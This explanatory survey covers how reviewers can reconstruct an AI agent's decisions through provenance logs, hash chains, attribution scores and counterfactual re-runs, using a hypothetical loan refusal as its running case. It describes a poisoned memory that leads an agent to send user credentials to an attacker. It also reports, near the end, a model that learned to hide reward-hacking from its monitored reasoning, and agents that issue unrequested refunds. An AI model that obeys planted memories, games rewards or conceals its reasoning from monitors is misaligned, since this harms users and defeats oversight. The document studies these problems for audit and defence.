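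The 19-point gain may overstate the value of better boundaries, because the new divisions also excluded ordinary messages. The researchers had drawn all their answers from tool calls and results, so excluding those messages left less irrelevant text to search. The histories were also synthetic, though the agents' commands ran on real operating systems.

Another reason to doubt that the graph would help as much with summaries is that some of its links require exact matches. They connect a tool's output to a later tool call that contains the same file name, web address or identifier. When the researchers removed these links, the graph's contribution disappeared. A summary that turns a named contract into "some irregular freelance income" would leave no identifier to match.

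### What a correct link does not establish

A link can correctly identify a statement's source even when the source is false. If the applicant had forged her contract, the record would still trace the figure of 700 to it. But a reviewer who knows the source knows what to check, and in this case could check the contract with the client.

The source may also have been true once but no longer apply. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a team of agents planning a trip. One agent leaves with an accurate itinerary, and the others change the hotel while it is away. When it returns, its memory still matches the itinerary it saved, but acting on that memory would send the travellers to the wrong hotel. In the loan case, the link to the contract would likewise remain correct after the client cancelled the retainer.

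Before an agent may use an old memory, a program called TRACE checks it against everything that has changed. TRACE did no better than ordinary memory systems on explicit changes, which are easier to handle, such as a new booking that replaces an old one. It helped more when a change made a memory obsolete without mentioning it, as when a new destination makes a recommended train useless. In a test with one model, the agent handled 52.3% of such cases correctly with TRACE, compared with 30.0% with the best of five simpler methods. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lighter methods, and a method that needs more computation scored higher than TRACE on part of the test.

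A link from the refusal to the summary also does not establish that a particular line in the summary influenced the decision. The model received the line about freelance income, but its decision may have depended only on the salary.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A provenance record is also of limited use in a dispute if the lender can quietly change it. Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of agent-tracing systems and report that none mentions any protection against this. A log that the operator can edit is good enough for fixing bugs, but an outside auditor has to trust that the operator hasn't altered it.

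A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, or hash, that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

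hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ)

Suppose the lender's log has four entries: the applicant sent the contract, the agent opened it, compaction produced the summary, and the agent refused the loan. If an employee later deletes the second entry, the later hashes no longer match the entries.

The employee could recalculate the hashes in almost no time, so the chain protects the log only if someone outside the lender's control has a copy of a recent hash. The lender could, for example, print h₄ on the refusal letter. Any later change to the four entries would produce a different final hash, and the applicant could use her letter to prove the change. Entries that the lender added after sending the letter would need a later hash to protect them.

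Hashes could also help if the lender has deleted the contract under a retention rule. If the log contains the hash of the original file, the applicant can show that her copy is the same document she sent on day 2. This works only if her copy is identical to the original file, since a new scan of the same page would have a different hash.

Hashes can protect the working context in the same way. Before TRACE gives memories to a returning agent, it signs the whole set and includes a hash of each item. An auditor with that set could later check which memories the agent had received. If an item is encrypted, the auditor can only use its hash to confirm that it hasn't changed, and still can't read it.

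An intact log may still be incomplete or wrong. A hash chain shows that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, but it can't reveal an event that the software never logged, such as the clerk's telephone call with the applicant. It also preserves mistaken links along with correct ones. The survey notes that completeness is especially hard to measure because the log has no record of what is missing. It suggests testing the logging software on artificial runs where another program records everything, then counting what the software misses.

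### The sources a summary leaves out

Even a complete and accurate set of links from a summary to its sources can't lead to anything the summary omits, because the links start from what it contains. If the day-5 summary had read only "salary 2,400", its one link would lead to the payslip, and nothing would point to the contract. A reviewer would find that the figure matches the payslip exactly and might reasonably conclude that the summary was sound.

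TierMem has this limitation too. Each of its summary entries links to a page of the raw record, but important details on a page may have no summary entry. The agent can still find the contract by searching the pages, but only if the router first decides the summary isn't enough.

To reveal omissions, the record must also list the documents the model received for compaction. PROV supports this by distinguishing use from derivation. A reviewer could then compare the documents in the lender's files (D), those the model received (R) and those the summary links to (L).

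- A document in D but not in R was *stored but not retrieved* for that compaction.
- A document in R but not in L was probably *summarized away*, as the contract would be if the summary mentioned only the salary.
- A fact that was *never recorded* isn't in any of the lists, so the comparison can't reveal it.

Keeping the list of what the model received takes little extra work, because the software has to assemble that input anyway. The list is also more reliable than the links, which depend on the model's own citations or on someone's later judgment. A lender that can keep only one of the two should probably choose the list.

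Most of the candidates for review that the comparison produces will be harmless, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. By day 5, R might contain hundreds of messages and documents that don't matter. The reviewer can use the lender's rule to narrow down the candidates. For a refusal based on income, she would look for documents in R but not in L that mention regular payments to the applicant, and a program could do much of that search.

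Comparing whole documents would still miss the omission in the original example. The summary there mentions freelance income, so it could properly link to the contract while leaving out the 700 a month, and the contract would appear in all three lists. The reviewer would find the missing amount only by opening the contract and comparing it with the summary line, unless the record listed individual facts as well as documents. Wang and colleagues mention PaperTrail, a tool for answering questions about research papers, which does something like this. It breaks answers and sources into separate claims and shows the reader which evidence an answer left out.

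The list also needs to record exactly what text the model received. Software such as OpenClaw shortens long tool results before summarizing them, so recording only that the model read the contract could be misleading. The study of retrieval identified each passage by its step, field and character range, which would avoid this problem.

A record this precise would put the applicant in a much better position. If it showed that the paragraph with the 700 a month was in the compaction's input on day 5, but the summary left the amount out, she could establish that the lender's agent had read the figure and lost it. If it showed instead that the paragraph had never reached the model, the fault would lie in how the software prepared the contract, and the lender would know to look for other long documents it had cut the same way.

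## How attribution finds which information influenced a decision

A provenance record can show what was in the agent's working context on day 9, but not which parts led to the refusal. Attribution methods estimate how much each piece of information influenced a particular output.

### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to produce it. The difference is clearest when the model makes a mistake. If it misreads the retainer contract and writes that the retainer has ended, nothing in the file supports that sentence, but the contract still caused it. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues similarly note that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

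A source can also support a statement without having caused it. Suppose the lender has its agent cite a source for each reason in a refusal letter. The letter gives the applicant's salary as 2,400 and cites her payslip. The payslip does show that figure, but it wasn't in the working context on day 9, so the agent must have taken the figure from the summary.

This citation would be correct but unfaithful under the definitions in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). A citation is faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The applicant mostly needs correct citations, because she wants to know whether the lender has her facts right. The lender also needs faithful ones to fix whatever went wrong.

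### How far to trust a model's own citations

The easiest way to find out what a decision was based on is to ask the model for citations. Wallat and colleagues tested how faithful such citations are in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents and a model answers from them. They gave Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and had the model answer again.

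The added phrase contains almost no information about the question, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words. When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked: the same context without the planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Their model cited these passages 79–90% of the time after planting, but 100% of the time without any planting, because the researchers had chosen passages that it already cited. The 55% in the original study is therefore hard to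 interpret.

The control rate is zero for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, so any change is due to the planted words. Planting four words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

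These rates come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could also count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the planted words were in that passage.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the process that produces citations. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question contained the same name, such as "Uganda". The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest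 influences. The model can apparently choose a citation through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

These models are all old or small by current standards, and the tests used short factual questions, so the rates may not hold for a lender's agent. I would still use an agent's citations as a guide to which documents to read, and look elsewhere for evidence of what caused a refusal.

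### Removing an item and measuring the change

A more direct test is to take an item out of the working context and see how much the decision changes. For a decision d and an item i, the removal score is

removal score of i = P(d | all items) − P(d | all items except i)

where P is the probability that the model makes that decision. An item can be a document, a sentence or a single word. A positive score means that the item made the decision more likely, and a negative one that it made the decision less likely.

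Suppose the agent refuses the loan with probability 0.95 when it has the whole summary. Removing the line about freelance income lowers the probability to 0.90, and removing the salary instead lowers it to 0.15, because the agent would then usually ask for more information. The freelance line scores 0.05 and the salary 0.80, so the refusal depended mostly on the salary.

Leave-one-out attribution needs a separate run for every item. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers shortcuts, such as testing groups of sentences before individual ones or replacing the model that made the decision with a smaller one. Scores from smaller substitutes match the original model's scores less closely.

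### Regression over random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many items at once:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a number of random versions of the context, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would produce its original response.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

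The researchers fit the formula to log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p, because p can't go below 0 or above 1. They use Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing the sentences one by one would have taken 98 versions.

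In tests with two models and three sets of questions and articles, ContextCite matched or outperformed the alternatives. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model connects different parts of its input. It did almost as well as ContextCite with one model but poorly with the other. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

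Its linear formula assumes that the effects of different sentences add up. They often do, but may not when an agent has the same information in several places.

### When two items each suffice

In a variant of the loan case, the agent does open the retainer contract on day 9, so the 700 a month is in its working context. But the summary line calls the freelance income irregular, and a note the agent retrieved from an earlier application calls it unreliable. Either item gives the agent a reason to leave the 700 out. If it has one or both, it refuses the loan with probability 0.9. If it has neither, it adds the 700 to 2,400 and refuses with probability 0.1.

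Removing the summary line leaves the note in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the line's removal score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The note also scores 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem. They divide a joint result among the participants by imagining that they join one at a time, in every possible order. If v(S) is the probability of refusal when the agent has only the items in S, then

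Shapley value of i = the average, over all orders, of v(items before i, plus i) − v(items before i)

The summary line and the note can be added in two orders. In either order, the first item raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8, and the second adds nothing. Each item's average contribution across the two orders is therefore 0.4, and the two averages sum to 0.8, the full effect of having both.

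A removal score of 0 means that correcting this item alone would not have changed the refusal, so a lender that corrects only the summary will probably refuse the applicant again. But the item may still have contributed to the refusal. A lender that tested the two errors separately could truthfully report that neither had made a difference, even though together they caused it to refuse the loan.

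A Shapley value of 0.4 tells the reviewer that both items deserve attention, but not what would happen if the lender corrected one of them. Three quite different situations give the same value:

| | Refusal with neither | With one | With both | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either item is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The effects add up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
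| Both items are needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Correcting one item would not change the risk of refusal in the top row but would almost eliminate it in the bottom row. A reviewer who has narrowed the case to two suspect items should therefore test all four combinations and report the probability of refusal for each.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) proves a general version of the result for an agent's memories. When any one of several memories is enough to cause the same harm, removing them one at a time gives each a score of 0, while Shapley values divide the harm equally among them. Ten copies of the false note would therefore get Shapley values of only 0.08 each, so an error that an agent has copied into many notes could look minor in every one.

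The researchers also tested this on an agent that answered questions from five retrieved memories, one or two of which they had falsified. In 285 cases where two false memories duplicated each other, removing one memory at a time identified 12.3% of the false memories, while Shapley values estimated from random orders identified 83.2%. With only one false memory, the gap was much smaller (68.3% against 83.2%).

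Shapley values picked out the false memories and nothing else in 47.0% of all 745 cases, compared with 54.2% for ProxySPEX, another method tested. In three examples of duplicated errors that the researchers describe in detail, ContextCite flagged at most one of the two. Its formula can in principle credit both items, and an ordinary regression on the four probabilities above would give each 0.4. But ContextCite uses Lasso, which penalizes nonzero weights and so may drop an item whose effect is hard to distinguish from another's.

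### Tracing an agent's actions to its memories

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply attribution to everything an agent has gathered, including messages, tool results and memories. They reveal the history to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the probability of the action it eventually took. They then score each sentence in the most influential steps by what happens when they remove it and when they keep only that sentence.

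In one case, a customer asked about a delayed delivery and the agent issued a refund that nobody had requested. Attribution traced the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. In another case, an agent told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential sentence came from an earlier message in which the user reported earning $800 thanks to an expensive laptop.

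Human annotators had also picked the highest-scoring sentence in 94% of tests, compared with 81% for ContextCite and for single removals. But the study covers only eight constructed histories. The annotators also marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have caused the action, so agreement with them doesn't establish the true cause. The step-by-step measure also depends on order. In the two-item example, if both items came after the contract, the earlier one would get all the credit.

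A memory can score high on relevance and attention without having influenced the decision. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories, including a harmless one that scored high on both measures and a routine-looking one that contained an attacker's payment address. The agent sent the user's credentials to that address, and only neutralizing the routine-looking memory prevented it. To find such memories, DriftGuard has a model rewrite one memory at a time to remove the suspect content, then reruns the rest of the task. This is too slow to do while an agent is working, so the researchers use the results to train a model that predicts which memories are dangerous. Someone reviewing a disputed decision could usually wait for the full test.

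Records of past runs can provide some evidence of influence without any new runs. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, had a language model read the records of 8,000 software-repair runs and judge which of the memories that agents received had shaped their actions. To count, a memory generally had to supply a specific detail that the agent used and couldn't have got elsewhere. Agents acted on 714 memories, and they first acted on 51.8% of these at a later step than the one at which the memory arrived. Between 51% and 80% of the relevant memories went unused, depending on the memory system.

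Xu and colleagues describe this as a judgment about observed behavior because they didn't test what the agents would have done without the memory. This kind of judgment suits software repair, where a remembered file name can turn up in a command, but a lender's agent that discounts a retainer because of an old note may leave no such trace.

Other recent work uses similar methods to decide which memories an agent should keep or retrieve. *ConMem* (2026) judges whether a memory is worth keeping by comparing a model's responses to invented future questions with and without that memory. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes MemLens, a system that bases the same choice on Shapley values. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) estimates the Shapley values of stored rules by running a model with random subsets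 of them, then uses those values to adjust each rule's weight in retrieval. These scores estimate how useful a memory tends to be. A generally useful memory could still have caused one wrong refusal, so a lender shouldn't offer such a score as evidence about a particular applicant.

### Cost, probabilities and long chains of steps

A working context of 100,000 tokens might contain 4,000 sentences. At the price Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, each run over the full context costs about $1, so removing each sentence in turn would cost about $4,000. Running 200 random versions, each with half the sentences, would cost about $100, though that may be too few to score so many sentences reliably. Computing exact Shapley values is impractical at this scale, because even 20 items have more than a million combinations.

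A reviewer can avoid most of this work by testing whole documents first, then testing the sentences only in documents that affect the decision. But if two documents contain the same error, removing just one doesn't change the decision, so the reviewer may never test the sentences in either. Starting with a short list of possible causes also helps. The five memories in the study by Yang and colleagues, for example, have only 32 combinations, so a reviewer can test them all.

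ContextCite and the method of Qian and colleagues both need the probability that the model assigns to its original response. A lender that rents a model from a provider may not be able to get this probability, but it could instead run the decision many times and count the refusals. With a refusal rate around 0.9, the difference between two batches of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to detect an effect of 0.8, but not to tell a score of 0.05 from chance.

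Counting refusals also has an advantage for yes-or-no decisions, because it measures the outcome the applicant cares about. The probability of the original response depends on its exact wording, so removing a sentence from the context can lower it even when the agent would still refuse but word the letter differently. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which calculates Shapley values for an agent's tools, measures how similar the responses are instead, but a refusal and an approval can share most of their words.

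Attribution is also harder when the summary is encrypted, like the one OpenAI's compaction service produces. The lender could remove the whole summary and measure the effect, but it couldn't remove a single line to test whether that line influenced the decision.

Long tasks make the scores harder to interpret because an item can influence a decision through earlier steps. Suppose the note about unreliable income was in the context on day 7 and led the agent not to ask the applicant for proof. Removing the note from the day-9 context might change nothing, because the proof would still be missing, so its score would be close to 0. To measure the note's full effect, the reviewer would have to remove it on day 7 and rerun everything after that, including any compaction.

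### Evidence that gets no score

The most serious limit for the applicant is that attribution ranks only what was in the working context. In the original loan case, the retainer contract wasn't in that context on day 9, so it gets no score. This is different from a score of 0, which means someone tested the item and found no effect.

A list of scores can easily hide the fact that a document was missing. Shapley values always add up to the whole change in the probability of refusal, so the values for the salary, the freelance line and the income rule would appear to explain the refusal completely.

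The scores can even cause a reviewer to miss the mistake. In the removal example above, the salary scored 0.80 and the line about freelance income only 0.05. A reviewer who checked only the highest-scoring item would compare the salary with the payslip and find it correct. The error was in the freelance line, but deleting that line made little difference because the harm came from the 700 it left out.

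Part of the problem can be solved when an agent stored a fact but didn't retrieve it. Xu and colleagues describe a method called Causal Memory Policy, which randomly varies the memories an agent receives, so it can estimate the value of entries that the original search missed. The method would help this applicant only if the contract, or a note with its amount, were among the candidate memories. A reviewer who has the list of documents that went into the compaction can instead add the contract to the day-9 context and run the decision again.

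## Reconstructing a decision afterwards, and the limits of doing so

Reconstructing a decision means working out afterwards what it was based on. A reviewer can do this in three ways: replay the log to recover the text the model had, run the day-9 decision again with the contract added, or ask the agent why it refused. Replaying the log can establish that the 700 a month was missing on day 9, and a re-run can estimate how much that mattered. The agent's own answer is the easiest evidence to get and the least reliable.

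### Replaying the log

Replay rebuilds an earlier state of the agent by applying the events its software recorded, in order, and stopping just before the decision. In the loan case, it would rebuild the working context by loading everything from the first five days, swapping in the stored summary where compaction happened, adding whatever came afterwards and stopping on day 9.

Replay works even if the model is unpredictable, because it doesn't call the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every reply from a model or tool together with a hash of the request. When the replayed agent makes the same request, the software returns the stored reply. A strict mode also compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. This catches unrecorded inputs, such as a reading of the computer's clock.

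*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for an exact replay:

1. The task, the code and the settings are the same as before.
2. The agent's own software always does the same thing when it gets the same inputs.
3. The log contains every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent.
4. The replay checks that each stored reply belongs to the request it answers.

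Compaction makes the third condition especially important, because the summary is itself a model reply. If the lender kept the documents but not the summary, the replay could not continue past day 5.

Writing a new summary from the same documents wouldn't establish what the agent's original summary said, because the two could differ. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, five of the 20 summaries kept the user's order not to act and 15 dropped it.

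A reviewer could not recover the text of a summary from a stored hash of it. The same would be true of prompts and replies logged by the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, which by default keeps only their hashes to limit the data it holds.

An outside auditor may not need to run the lender's system. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that saves its complete state every five minutes by default and writes logs that an auditor can read with ordinary tools while the agent is switched off.

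### Running the decision again with something changed

Replay recovers what the model had, but not what it would have done with something else. For that, the reviewer needs a counterfactual re-run. *Beyond Skill Evolution* describes the basic design: *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and samples the decision many times from each version. If s is the saved summary, x the other input on day 9 and r the retainer contract, the reviewer compares repeated draws of

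d from M(s + x) with repeated draws of d′ from M(s + r + x).

Another design lets the agent continue after the change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from the results of one search and replays the task from there. This captures effects on later steps, but it takes more computation, and the later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the document. The refusal is the last step in the loan case, so the first design is enough to test what effect the missing contract had on day 9.

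Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, used the first design to study compaction. Their agent ran on the model MiniMax-M3, worked in a set of simulated apps and compacted its history the way OpenClaw does. The researchers held the decision point fixed, changed only the version of the history the model received, and sampled its next action repeatedly.

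One experiment examined the last decision of each task, when the agent should recognize that it has finished. The researchers sampled 10 next actions for each version of the history. With the full history, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 44.6% of samples with the summary and 77.2% with only the most recent part of the history.

The other experiment covered decisions throughout the task and sampled 24 next actions under each of four contexts. To compare them, the researchers used total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible actions and halves the sum:

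distance = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

A distance of 0 means that the two contexts lead to the same mix of actions, and 1 means that they have no action in common. After a correction for sampling noise, the distances from the full history were:

| What the model received | Distance from full history |
|---|---|
| The previous summary, with newer events word for word | 0.149 |
| An updated summary that absorbed the newer events | 0.233 |
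| The previous summary, without the newer events | 0.289 |

The updated summary carried over some of the effect of recent events, but well under half of what the word-for-word version did. Min and colleagues couldn't tell whether the summary had left out or distorted something, or the model had made poor use of what was there. Limits of a few thousand tokens are also far tighter than a lender would use. The full history isn't a standard of correctness either, since the agent recognized the end of a task more often with the truncated history.

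### Ninety refusals against twelve

Suppose the lender saved the day-9 context and still has access to the same model. A reviewer runs the decision 100 times on the summary and gets 90 refusals. She restores the retainer, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs it another 100 times. This time she gets 12 refusals.

The refusal rate falls from 0.90 to 0.12, a difference of 0.78. The standard error of that difference is

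√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.044

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.87. With only two outcomes, the difference is also the total variation distance, so losing the retainer moved this decision far more than compaction moved the average decision in the study by Min and colleagues.

The reviewer should run a third batch that replaces the contract with an irrelevant document of the same length. Lee and colleagues found that adding random facts to a summary restored some of the original judgments about companies, so part of any change may come from having more text. If the rate stays near 0.90 with the irrelevant document, the contract's content made the difference.

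The lender's rule requires approval for a documented income of 3,100 a month, so the 12 remaining refusals (12% of runs) are also errors. The agent is misapplying the rule or discounting freelance income, and a better summary won't fix that.

These numbers describe a tendency. An agent with this summary usually refuses this applicant, but usually doesn't if it also has her contract. But the lender made one decision, and the original refusal might have happened even if the agent had also had the contract.

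The two refusal rates, 90% with the summary alone and 12% with the retainer restored, limit how likely it is that the original decision depended on the missing retainer. Suppose 100 runs with the summary alone are each paired with a run that has the retainer restored and uses the same random draws. Of the summary-only runs, 90 would end in refusal. At most 12 of those 90 could also end in refusal with the retainer, so at least 78 would have a different outcome. At most 88 could, because only 88 runs with the retainer avoid refusal. If the original decision was a typical draw, the chance that it depended on the retainer is therefore between 78/90 and 88/90, or roughly 87% to 98%, before allowing for sampling error in the two rates.

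More runs would make both rates more precise but wouldn't settle where in that range the truth lies. The obstacle is the first of the three usual steps in working out a counterfactual, which *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) gives as abduction (recovering the conditions in which the event happened), intervention (changing one of them) and prediction (working out the result with the rest unchanged). A saved context recovers most of those conditions, but not the random draws behind the original reply. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that reusing the same random numbers is hard anyway once the two texts diverge.

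### Randomness in the sampling and in the arithmetic

A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, so a single re-run proves little. Min and colleagues ran 168 tasks twice each with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Using OpenClaw's summarizing instruction, the agent solved 83.3% of tasks at least once but only 59.5% both times, so nearly a quarter of the tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other. With the full history, about a sixth did.

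Consistency is poor evidence that an agent is right, so a lender that pointed to the 90 refusals as a sign of consistency would not show that they were correct. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) cites results from thousands of runs of tool-using agents in which consistency and accuracy had no detectable correlation.

A hosted model can give different outputs for the same input even when random choice is turned off and it always takes the most likely token. Chips round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits of a result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider usually processes many customers' requests together, and that the size of the batch can change this order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. The decision to refuse the applicant could therefore have depended,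 very slightly, on how busy the provider's servers were on day 9.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests of numerical noise on 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Even with random sampling turned off, reasoning models produced different text across these setups within about 100 tokens on nearly every problem. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied much less, by up to 9%, though some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out. Numerical noise is probably a minor worry for a decision that comes out the same way in 90% of runs, but it matters more when the odds are close to even.

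Engineers can make a model repeat its output exactly on one type of chip by using calculations that don't depend on batch size, though this slows the main operation by about 20%. Newer methods extend this to different types of chip. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices), already replays exactly. But a lender that rents its model can't count on this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that recording the seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output.

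Even if the agent always gave the same answer to the same text, that would mostly help a reviewer confirm the original refusal. Restoring the contract changes the text, and the agent's one answer to the new text could depend on an accident such as how the reviewer worded the restored line. She would still want to try several wordings and count how often each answer came up.

### Retired models and changed databases

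If the provider has withdrawn the model since the refusal, the reviewer can replay the log but can't rerun the decision. A hosted model may also change without notice. In a later description of his recording system for agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls rerunning an agent "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

Substituting a similar model is risky, because models that perform about equally well on full histories can differ greatly on summaries. In tests by Min and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% of tasks without compaction and Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 82.7%. With OpenClaw's summarizing instruction, MiniMax-M3 solved 71.4% and Kimi-K2.7-Code only 46.1%. Each model wrote its own summaries, so the gap may come from how the models write summaries as much as from how they read them. A reviewer who gave the substitute model the saved day-9 summary would avoid differences in writing but not in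 reading. A lender that runs a model with public weights can avoid both by keeping a copy of the model.

The outside world changes as well. Suppose the agent looked up the applicant's client in a company register on day 9 and found it trading, but the client closed two months later. A re-run that consulted the live register would refuse the applicant for a reason that didn't exist at the time, so the reviewer should supply the recorded result instead. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes plain that replay shows only that the run is consistent with its own record, not that the world still resembles that record.

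*Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a fixed list of tool responses isn't enough if the agent makes different requests, so the experiment needs a rule for unmatched requests. This matters especially in counterfactual re-runs, which are meant to give the agent a reason to behave differently. With the contract restored, the agent might try to verify the client's bank details, which it didn't do on day 9, so there would be no recorded response. The reviewer could stop the run there and count the verification request as a third outcome, besides refusal and approval.

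In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, the system supplied every model reply from its records in all ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because it couldn't yet substitute recorded tool results. A later version can substitute them for many tools, although he hasn't repeated the evaluation. Reviewers also have to keep a re-run away from live systems, or it could send the applicant another refusal letter.

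### Steps that nobody logged

A reconstruction can be only as complete as the log. Akka's *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a guide from a company that sells software for agents, describes reconstruction from the software's event journal as exact. That can be true of everything the journal received, but the guide also explains that the software can mask personal data before it writes an event. A loan applicant's income is personal data, so a badly configured mask could leave the disputed figure blank in the record.

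In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, the recorder captured all the expected model calls and all the expected calls through a common tool protocol. But it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, because it didn't record some types of event. By default, it also lets the agent continue when recording fails. This is reasonable for a business that needs its agent to keep working, but it means the agent may have acted during a gap in the log.

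The reviewer can fill some gaps in the log from other records. If the log lacks the register lookup but the register keeps dated entries, she can find out what the register held on day 9. She cannot do the same for the clerk's telephone call, which left no such record.

### Many histories behind one summary

Better recording and more predictable hardware could ease all of these problems, but they can't help a reviewer who has only the summary, because many different histories could have produced the same summary.

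The day-5 summary is consistent with either a retainer of 700 a month or odd jobs that bring in 200. A reviewer can re-run the decision with each of these restored to see how the agent would respond, but she can't tell from the summary which one was true.

A reviewer who has only the summary could try to estimate whether the applicant has a retainer or does odd jobs. Suppose that of every 100 applicants with freelance income, 20 have a retainer and 80 do odd jobs, and that the summarizer writes "some irregular freelance income" for 6 of the 20 and 72 of the 80. Of the 78 people whose summaries contain that line, only 6, or about 8%, have a retainer. A reviewer who reasoned well from the summary would therefore conclude that this applicant, who does have a retainer, probably does odd jobs. A more accurate summarizer makes this problem worse for the people it still misdescribes, because reviewers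 have more reason to believe what it writes.

Sometimes the rest of the summary narrows the possibilities. If it also recorded "total documented income 3,100", subtraction would give the missing 700. A second source, such as the contract or a year of bank statements, can also settle the question by ruling out the possibility that she had only odd jobs.

### Asking the agent why

If someone at the lender asks the model in March why it refused a loan in January, the model generates an explanation that fits whatever text the software gives it in March. If that text is the day-9 context, the explanation will cite the 2,400, but with the full record it may mention the contract and acknowledge the mistake. That would be useful, as a new colleague's reading of the file would be, but it wouldn't be a recollection of what happened on day 9.

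The reasoning that many models write before they answer is a better source, if the lender kept it and can read it. The model writes it at the time of the decision, and the answer depends on it at least in part. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a second model could detect cheating on programming tasks far better by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions and outputs. On day 9 the agent might have written "freelance income unverified, exclude it", which would show the lender that the word "irregular" had mattered.

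Written reasoning can also leave out what drove an action. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

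In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, and cheating on training tasks is different from refusing a loan, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to decisions of that kind. Even so, the model already failed to mention its shortcut in about one case in nine at the start of training.

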